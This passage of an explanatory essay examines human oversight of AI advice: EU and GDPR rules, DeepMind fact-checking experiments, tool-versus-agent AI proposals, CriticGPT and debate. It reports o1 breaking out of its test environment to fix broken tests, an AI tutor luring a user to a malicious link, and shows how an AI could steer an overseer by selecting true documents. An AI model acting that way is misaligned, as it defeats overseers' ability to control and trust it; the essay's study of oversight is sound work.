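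The high-risk category has two routes into it. One covers products, including medical devices, that need a safety assessment by an outside body. The other covers a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education, policing and the courts. Article 6(3) provides an exemption from the second route only, so a maker of mammography software can't use it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the conditions. A system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and must do one of four things:

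- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person reviews it properly;
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

The last condition seems to exempt pointing. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of software that organises the information in CVs to make a recruiter's search easier. But if the software sorts 300 applications into groups and the recruiter reads only the first group, it has determined the outcome for everyone in the other groups without recommending anyone.

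The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close some of these gaps. A provider could not avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person to the process. It also could not split a system into harmless-looking parts, because authorities would assess the parts together. A preparatory tool would lose the exemption if its output materially influenced how someone examined an individual case. Any system that profiles people would be ineligible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* that the exemptions must be interpreted narrowly. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

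This is partly a test of influence, but the provider has to apply it before selling the system, so it has to predict that influence from the intended purpose and conditions of use. The recruiter's habit of stopping after the first group might not appear in the description of either. Providers that claim the exemption still have to register the system and document their reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see.

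None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit some of the AI Act's requirements. The Commission could limit Article 14 for medical devices, so it is still unclear how much the article will add for a radiologist in 2028.

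### When a score is the decision

European data protection law has a test based more directly on what people do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent are exempt, but all require safeguards.

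Under guidelines that data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee's sign-off is only a token gesture. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores.

A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method in general terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But on the facts before the Court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

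The Court reasoned in part that applicants would be left without protection if the score counted as advice and only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. An applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have no duty to explain it.

| Rule | What it depends on | Who applies it, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
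| American image-software categories | The function the maker intends, such as marking or characterising | The maker and the FDA, before sale |
| American decision-support exemption | The type of data, the form of the advice and whether a doctor can review its basis | The maker, before sale |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The task and its expected influence on decisions | The provider, before sale |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | How strongly the user draws on the output | Companies in advance, and courts or regulators if there is a dispute |

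The SCHUFA test would cover many tools that a test based on the output's format would miss. SCHUFA gave the bank a score without recommending what to do. The case was about contracts and a number, so a court might not extend it to marks on a scan, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the output being a number.

Influence is hard to measure, though. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its decisions agree with the score, but the score may not have caused them. Imagine two banks that each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Without the scores, the first would have refused 90 of them and the second only 30. The scores therefore add 5 refusals at the first bank and 65 at the second, although both banks' records look the same. To measure this difference, someone would have to hide or change the score in some cases, as Blomberg's team did with cardiac arrest alerts,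 or find a natural experiment like the one in Kentucky.

A test of influence can also produce odd results. It is more likely to treat a very accurate tool as the decision-maker than a poor tool that everyone ignores, because users should rely heavily on the accurate one. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI had little influence when it alone flagged a woman, since radiologists usually overruled it, but that did not make the women safer. The test also makes a supplier's legal duties depend on how its customers use its output, which the supplier may not know.

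Format tests are cruder, but a company can apply them before it sells anything. They aren't arbitrary, because the hotline experiment showed that format affects influence. A format test is weakest when the software displays nothing, because the format then gives almost no indication of how strongly people are relying on the software.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) disputes the assumption behind most of these rules, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies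 expect of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, often without being able to tell the two apart.

The second, more troubling step of the argument is that if people can't provide the oversight, requiring it creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own, because an official will supposedly catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The rule then helps justify using the algorithm while failing to protect people from it.

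Green says an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the official and automate everything.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the AI Act already avoids the worst version of this problem. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself make a high-risk system low-risk. The provider must also meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, so oversight doesn't replace the need for a sound system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

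They can also point out that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several others, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity and making someone accountable. An official may do these things well even if she is poor at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. But the article also criticizes lawmakers who add a person to a system without specifying what that person is for.

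This reply gives a convincing reason to involve a person, but it doesn't answer Green's point about evidence. Someone who takes responsibility for a decision she couldn't realistically have corrected is accountable only formally, yet the consequences can be real, as they were when jurors blamed radiologists for missed bleeds. Training and authority don't establish that she can catch the errors. If oversight is one of the reasons for allowing a system, somebody should test whether the oversight works.

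For medical images, much of the data needed to measure over-reliance may already exist. In Lung-CAD's reader study, every reader interpreted the same 244 cases with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. The manufacturer reported the average gain, but it could also have reported how readers did, with and without help, on the cases where the software failed to mark an overinflated lung. A single study might contain few such cases, so the estimate would be rough unless regulators required manufacturers to include more. But it would measure over-reliance in the strict sense, which the software's category and a warning on its label cannot do.

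## People checking AI-written claims with AI help

The law students who reviewed debt cases saw the AI's labels and quotations together, so that experiment couldn't show which of the two helped. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested the two separately in another task, where people check whether AI-written sentences are true.

Developers use people's ratings to train and evaluate language models, but raters who can't recognise a false answer will reward answers that only look good. Answers also get harder to check as models take on harder work. Researchers have therefore tried giving raters an AI assistant, an approach they call scalable or amplified oversight.

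In 2022, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant did alone or they did unaided. This is called complementarity, but a 2024 review cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that, on average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two would do alone.

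### Sentences written by Gemini

*Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

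The researchers then built an AI checker from a later Gemini model. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out exact quotations, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict as the checker's confidence.

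The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time when they worked alone. A majority vote of about five workers per sentence raised this to 80.6%, still below the AI. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is also below it.)

People could still help, because the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers let the AI decide whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the sentences this way raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones, although a range of other cut-offs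 also beat the AI alone.

### Ten ways of showing the same analysis

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people check the sentences it was unsure about. The researchers divided workers among ten conditions that showed different parts of the checker's output. In one, workers saw two complete analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

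The table shows how often individual workers were right about the 280 sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from working without help was not statistically significant. The three approximate figures come from the published regression results.

| What workers saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
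| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse (about 53%) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse (about 45%) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Worse (about 45%) |
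| Two opposed arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers who saw quotations and search results, without a verdict, did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the benefit when the AI was right but lowered performance by about 16 points when it was wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it happened despite several warnings in the display that the information could be misleading.

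The unaided baseline needs some care, because the paper gives two figures for it. The text says that workers without help were right about 67.3% of the 280 sentences, but the caption of a chart says 69.3%. The lower figure fits the rest of the data. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences, and

0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%.

The same calculation for workers with quotations gives 73.3%, exactly the published figure, so quotations improved accuracy by 6 points overall. (The 71.3% in this calculation is what individuals scored when the AI was right. By coincidence, it equals the majority vote's score on all 280 sentences in the earlier round.)

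Jain and colleagues describe quotations as the only format that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. This is true of the averages, but the statistical evidence is weaker. Three other formats also helped when the AI was right, and none of the three hurt significantly when it was wrong, although one came very close. Overall accuracy was significantly higher with quotations than with no help (*p* = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine formats with that baseline, so one result of this strength could be chance. Accuracy with quotations alone was also not significantly higher than with quotations, reasoning and verdicts together (73.3% against 69.8%).

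It is also less certain than it looks that quotations did no harm. The AI was wrong about roughly 110 of the 280 sentences, far more errors than the 14 missed cancers in Taib's study, but judging by the margins of error for the other formats, quotations could still have lowered accuracy on those sentences by five or six points. A drop as large as the 32 points in Taib's study is very unlikely.

Over-reliance persisted when the researchers offered other workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. With the bonus on offer, unaided workers did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, scoring 67.1%, but those who saw reasoning and verdicts still scored much lower. Among workers offered the bonus, quotations improved overall accuracy by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

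### How often the AI has to be wrong

Quotations did best partly because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences. Compared with no help, reasoning and verdicts added about 15 points when the AI was right and took away about 16 when it was wrong. Quotations added 8 points and 2.5 points. If *p* is the share of sentences on which the AI is wrong, the two formats produce the same average accuracy when

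14.7 × (1 − *p*) − 16.5 × *p* = 8 × (1 − *p*) + 2.5 × *p*,

which gives a *p* of about 26%. Among the 280 sentences *p* was 39.5%, so quotations came out ahead. Over all 1,918 it was only 12.3%, and if the effects were the same there, showing the verdicts would give the higher average. The effects probably differ on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues did find that some other formats beat quotations where the AI was more confident.

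Whether the AI should point or conclude therefore depends on the person's task. If the goal is the most correct ratings, showing the verdict is sometimes the better choice. If the person's job is to catch the AI's errors, the last column of the table matters most, and verdicts with reasoning did badly there no matter how rare the errors were.

### A wrong verdict with useful evidence

"Wrong" in this experiment describes the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations beside a wrong verdict may have been accurate, relevant and sufficient for a careful reader to reach the right answer. When mammography software fails to mark a cancer, the pointing itself has failed. The equivalent here would be a search that missed the one web page that settled the question. The study didn't count those cases separately.

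The routing makes this a bigger limitation. The comparison of formats covers only the 280 sentences meant for people, and on each of those at least 38% of the AI's own runs had reached the opposite verdict. Many of these sentences must have had evidence on both sides or too little of it, which is a gentler test than a set of quotations that all point the wrong way. (Deliberately misleading quotations would be harder still.)

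However, the quotations were not a neutral sample, because the researchers displayed the output of a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, workers read the same quotations that had led the AI to it. They still did no worse than people without help. A likely reason is that they could see where the quotations didn't fully support the claim, and could search the web themselves.

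Doing that takes time. Workers spent longer on each sentence with every kind of help than with none, and longest with search results alone. The gain from quotations may depend on that extra time, which a radiologist with a long worklist or a court clerk with four minutes per case may not have.

### When the raters had more practice

The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with all 1,918 sentences and allowed earlier participants to return. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided individuals scored 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Practice had therefore helped them slightly more than quotations had helped newcomers, though some may have remembered sentences from an earlier round.

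Quotations no longer helped these workers significantly. Those who saw the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those who saw none of it. The next table shows how this affected the combined system, in which the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of workers decided the other 280.

| Who decided the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
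| --- | --- |
| AI | 87.7% |
| Workers in the first round, without help | 89.3% |
| Workers with quotations, in a round open to returning workers | 91.3% |
| Practised workers without help | 90.3% |
| Practised workers with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised workers with the full output | 88.9% |

Jain and colleagues compare the study's best result, 91.3%, with 89.3% to show the value of quotations. But the workers in the 91.3% round had more practice than those in the first, which the researchers say may have raised the score. A fairer comparison is between practised workers with and without quotations, whose scores differ by 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The 91.3% round also collected more ratings per sentence than the later one (6.4 against 3.6), which makes a majority vote more reliable.

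This limits what we can conclude from the study about radiologists, judges or professional fact-checkers, who have far more practice than any of these workers. The safest prediction is that quotations would do them little harm but might not help them much either. The harm from showing everything did not disappear with practice. That fits the mammography experiments, in which readers with many years' experience still followed the software when it was wrong.

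### Errors that nobody reviewed

Even the best version of this system is far from pointing-only. The AI decided 85% of the sentences by itself and chose which ones people saw. This routing was essential to the result. Jain and colleagues report that when people judged every sentence, the AI's help made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

Let *r* be the share of sentences that go to people, *a* the AI's accuracy on the rest, and *h* the people's accuracy on their share. The accuracy of the combined system is

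(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *h*.

Here *r* is 14.6%, and the published figures imply that *a* is about 92.4%. If the people had made no mistakes, the system would have reached 93.5%. The AI made about 235 errors, and in about 125 of those cases it was confident enough to decide alone. More than half of its errors therefore never reached a person, so no change to the display could have helped anyone catch them.

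This resembles the problem of the unmarked cancer, except that a radiologist can still look at an unmarked mammogram, while nobody in this system looks at the sentence. Sending more sentences to people would expose more of the errors, but people would also overturn more correct verdicts, and the AI was almost always right on the sentences where it was most confident.

Routing also depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. The match was fairly close for this checker, but the researchers say it may not be for other systems.

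### Evidence for and against each answer

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a different way to withhold the verdict. As *Show me the evidence* describes it, his "evaluative AI" would give evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. A doctor weighing two diagnoses would see what supports and contradicts each, then decide.

Showing evidence about every option should address a weakness of ordinary pointing, because the reader has less to infer from what the AI didn't show. But the AI still chooses the evidence, and someone has to list the options first.

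The condition with two opposed arguments in the Google DeepMind study is a rough version of this idea. It didn't significantly change workers' accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong, which suggests that many of them ignored it. Jain and colleagues say the format may have been at a disadvantage because they had not trained the AI to argue both sides and because workers were shown twice as much text as in the next longest condition. Both analyses also included reasoning and a verdict, which Miller's proposal leaves out. But earlier studies they review found a similar pattern, in which opposed explanations reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject good advice.

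*Show me the evidence* is less of a test of Miller's idea than its title suggests. In the experiment, 208 online workers each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. The workers then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

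Workers used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else. But every group had both the verdict and the documents, so the experiment can't show what the documents contributed or whether anyone did worse than they would have alone.

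The study is more informative about whether people look at evidence when they have it. Almost two thirds of the workers opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people clicked on them 10% to 28% of the time. The workers probably looked more often because the documents were on the same screen, although being explicitly asked to check a claim may also have helped.

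Explanations seemed to take the place of reading. Among workers without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. This didn't lead those groups to use more wrong verdicts, but there were only two documents, both short. With a 55-page court file, a reviewer who read only the explanation would miss much more.

In the pilot sessions, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that people were concentrating on the documents and ignoring the AI's verdict and explanation. They changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a limit of five minutes per claim, which shifted attention back to the AI. Three people are too few to establish much, but this suggests that the question put to reviewers could matter as much as the display, because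 asking whether they accept the AI's verdict leads them to start from its answer rather than the evidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) is a doctoral thesis that reprints the same experiment as a chapter, so it isn't a second test. It does give a reason to prefer quotations to reasoning: an explanation can be clear and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Readers can check a quotation against its source, but not whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

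### Showing the AI's two best answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried to extend the Google DeepMind result beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain directed this project too. It used 1,886 questions, including difficult science problems, puzzles, and questions about long texts and about transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and the people were again online workers.

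Routing barely helped this time. The test used 952 questions, leaving out one set that was too easy for the AI and others used to tune the system. The AI answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of workers got 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its mistakes.

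The researchers also showed workers the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which the AI was least confident. Showing likely answers is closer to concluding than to pointing, but it leaves workers a choice.

| Workers' accuracy | Without suggestions | With two suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
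| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The 17.4-point gain when the AI was right is statistically significant, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong is not. Workers with suggestions did about as well as the AI alone (37.7%). Xu and colleagues conclude that people mostly adopted correct suggestions and seldom overrode incorrect ones.

They call this over-reliance, but by the strict definition it isn't, because workers did no worse on average when the AI was wrong than they had done unaided. The average hides some losses, since on 15 questions where neither suggestion was correct, most workers answered incorrectly after a majority had been right unaided. But with only about three workers per question, some majorities would change by chance. The unaided scores may also reflect some AI help, because the instructions let workers consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

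Workers who saw two suggestions on the screen seemed to favour the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. An AI that set out the evidence for each option, as Miller proposes, would also have to put something first, and the order it chose might steer people.

The deception transcripts come closest to what Miller had in mind. Workers had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, so the AI's two most likely answers were usually "yes" and "no", and its explanations amounted to a case for each. Seventeen of the 122 questions were of this kind. A majority of workers answered correctly on nine of them without help and on 13 when they saw the two cases. The AI alone got 14 right. The improvement is promising, but 17 transcripts are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the explanations did not include the evidence against each answer.

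Another method gave the AI more control over what people examined. The AI split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, asked a person about the rest, and combined the answers. This helped with questions that required several facts, since the person could look up each one.

On the deception transcripts, it got no correct answers out of 17. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get its user to click a malicious link. The assisting AI divided the case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A person could have answered every question correctly without learning that anything was wrong.

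Xu and colleagues suggest writing better instructions for dividing up such cases, or giving people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted. Highlighting is the simplest form of pointing, and the person would still have the full transcript and the original question. They have not yet tested it.

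## Proposals to limit powerful AI to advice

The workers in Xu's experiment were less accurate than a fairly small AI model. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than its overseers have proposed letting it advise people but not act. They worry less about accidental errors, such as the cancers that mammography software misses, than about an AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. Such an AI might leave something out because the omission helps it.

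### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an early version of the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky compared two kinds of AI, "tools" and "agents". Both first calculate from their data which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the calculation, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick its user, since it has no aim that doing so would serve.

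A tool in this sense recommends as well as points. Naming the best route is a recommendation, and Karnofsky wanted the tool to name the best action. His proposal lets people refuse the recommendation, as Kentucky's bail law did.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A person could ask it to justify any step of an explanation in more detail. This system would also give people conclusions, because a probability such as "80% likely" is an assessment of the answer.

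In one proposed use, Scientist AI would go beyond advice and act as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. People would decide how much risk to tolerate, but the software would apply that limit to each action.

Bengio and colleagues also consider that an election forecast might affect the result, so an AI could become more accurate by making its own predictions come true. They suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. That would remove an incentive to steer people, although people who read the forecast might still change their votes.

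### Whether agents would displace advisers

In the best-known objection, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that AIs limited to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act. The argument about efficiency is that an AI that has to wait for a person to approve every step will be slower than one that doesn't. The argument about intelligence is that learning itself involves decisions, such as which examples to study or which calculation to run next, and an AI that makes these decisions well will learn more.

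One reply is that such decisions needn't be dangerous, since an AI could choose its own training examples without having the power to send an email or move money. Another reply is that most of a model's intelligence may come from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of data, with the ability to act added afterwards. In that case, an adviser might be nearly as intelligent as an agent. But it would also be easy to turn into an agent, so the restriction would last only as long as everyone with access to the model kept to it.

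Following an adviser's recommendations could also end the restriction. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself may be the most capable resource available. The best plan might then be to let it act.

Karnofsky anticipated the argument that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, so the right response was security measures to stop them. That answer applies better to a rogue programmer than to a whole industry. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book companion website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

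The same page also objects, more fundamentally, that engineers can't get a docile tool just by intending to build one. Karnofsky assumed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action. But modern AI gets its behaviour from training, and the page argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Developers can still limit which accounts and machines a model can reach, but Karnofsky had presented tool AI as something that wouldn't need such containment.

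### What withholding a diagnosis could cost

A study that Microsoft published in October 2026 gives some idea of how much diagnostic accuracy may be lost when AI offers advice without conclusions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

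Suppose the AI and a physician made their mistakes independently. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would be right and the physician wrong about 53 times, and the physician would be right and the AI wrong about six times. A physician who kept to her own diagnosis whenever they disagreed would avoid about six of the AI's errors but make about 53 of her own. The real ratio is probably worse for her, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

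This is the loss from ignoring the AI altogether, and a version of MAI-DxO that only pointed would still help. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test of the system on the same cases. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and the physician or AI then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to a diagnosis.

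One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and misdiagnosed the patient, at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser and confirmed it with a blood test, at a cost of $795. A physician who saw only that question would probably have solved the case.

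In other cases, the hard part may be recognising a rare disease once all the results are in, and a suggested question wouldn't help much. The published scores compare the AI alone with physicians alone, so they don't measure how much of the 47-point gap either a pointing or a concluding version would close. Physicians might reject a concluding version's correct diagnoses, as radiologists did in the ScreenTrustCAD trial.

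The simulation also leaves out much of medicine. Nori and colleagues note that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. An AI that suspected a rare disease in everyone would have an advantage on such cases, though the emergency cases should reduce this problem. In the 2025 test, a language model with access to the case file answered the questions and made up plausible results for any test the published case didn't mention. Real patients forget things and describe their symptoms badly. The physicians were generalists working alone, and would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist.

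AI's advantage extends beyond simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of real emergency patients. But accurate diagnosis from records doesn't establish that patients have better outcomes.

In Microsoft's next study, at a Boston hospital, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Keeping the assessments separate makes the comparison fair, but the study won't show what physicians do with the AI's advice.

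### Steering a conclusion with true documents

An AI that displays no conclusions can still lead someone to one, because it chooses what she sees. Imagine an overseer who has to decide whether a claim is true and starts at 50%. Ten equally strong documents bear on it. Each document in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each one against halves them. Four are in favour and six are against, so all ten together would multiply the odds by

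2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 1/4,

which takes her from 50% to 20%. If the AI shows her only three of the four favourable documents, the odds become 8 to 1, and she ends up at 89%. Every document is genuine, and she has weighed each one correctly. Checking them again wouldn't help.

She could correct for the selection if she knew how the AI made it. The table assumes that each document independently has a two-in-three chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a one-in-three chance if it is false.

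| How the AI chooses | What the overseer sees | What she should believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three documents at random | Three in favour | 89% |
| Three documents from whichever side has more | Three in favour | 86% |
| Three favourable documents out of ten, if there are that many | Three in favour | 59% |
| Three favourable documents out of 100, if there are that many | Three in favour | 50% |
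| Every favourable document out of ten | Four in favour | 20% |

In the third row, an AI that always argues in favour will find at least three suitable documents 99.7% of the time if the claim is true and 70.1% of the time if it is false. Seeing three therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. With 100 documents, the AI could almost always find three, so seeing three would give her practically no evidence. In the last row, she can work out the right answer without reading the other six documents, because she knows they must all be against. Readers of mammograms made a similar inference from missing marks.

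So the same three documents can justify anything from 50% to 89%. To choose the right figure, the overseer has to know the rule and roughly how many documents exist, and be confident that the AI is following the rule. Most people would expect a helpful assistant to follow the rule in the second row. If she assumes that rule when the AI is arguing for one side, she ends up at 86% instead of 59%.

Even if she knows the rule, she can't always work out what the AI left out. At 59%, she is no longer misled, but she is still far from the 20% that the full set supports. To get closer, she has to see some of the other documents. Only one of the remaining seven favours the claim, so if she picks three of them herself, at least two will be against it.

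The quotations in the Google DeepMind experiment did no measurable harm, but that AI wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

### AI that points at flaws

A popular remedy is to have another AI look for problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example built at OpenAI, called CriticGPT. The researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained CriticGPT to find them. Each of its comments quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it, so the comment gives a verdict as well as pointing to a place.

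CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did and raised more trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false claims, the same tradeoff as with marks on mammograms.

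Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews. They often deleted comments but added them less often. They were therefore good at rejecting false marks, as Taib's readers were, but their reviews were no more thorough overall than CriticGPT's. Measuring over-reliance would require comparing reviews with and without CriticGPT on the bugs it missed.

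McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Some of that difference comes from the critic selecting answers for review, which is a real benefit, but some may come from reviewers accepting complaints that sounded convincing.

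McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on short programs but not on bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to. Newer models are much more capable, but no critic's list of comments can establish that a program has no serious bugs, which a programmer needs to know before approving it. A comment can still justify rejecting a program, because one real bug is enough and the programmer can confirm it by running the code.

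Debate is meant to deal with omissions more directly. Two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, so each has a reason to mention what the other left out. In early experiments, people judged answers to questions about short science-fiction stories they hadn't read. McAleese and colleagues report that these experiments showed debate could help people judge more accurately, and that accuracy rose when the debaters were more persuasive. They call this a "toy setting", though a valuable one for early research.

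In the example with ten documents, debate works only if each AI may show enough of them. If the limit is three each, the judge sees three documents on each side and stays at 50%. She reaches 20% only if the limit is at least six, because one side has four documents to show and the other has six. Debate also won't reveal a document that both AIs overlook.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge understood the dispute. Most experiments up to early 2025 recorded whether judges correctly accepted or rejected a solution, with much less focus on whether they had found the real flaw. Mammography studies that count every recall of a woman with cancer as a success have the same weakness.

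### What the overseer can check

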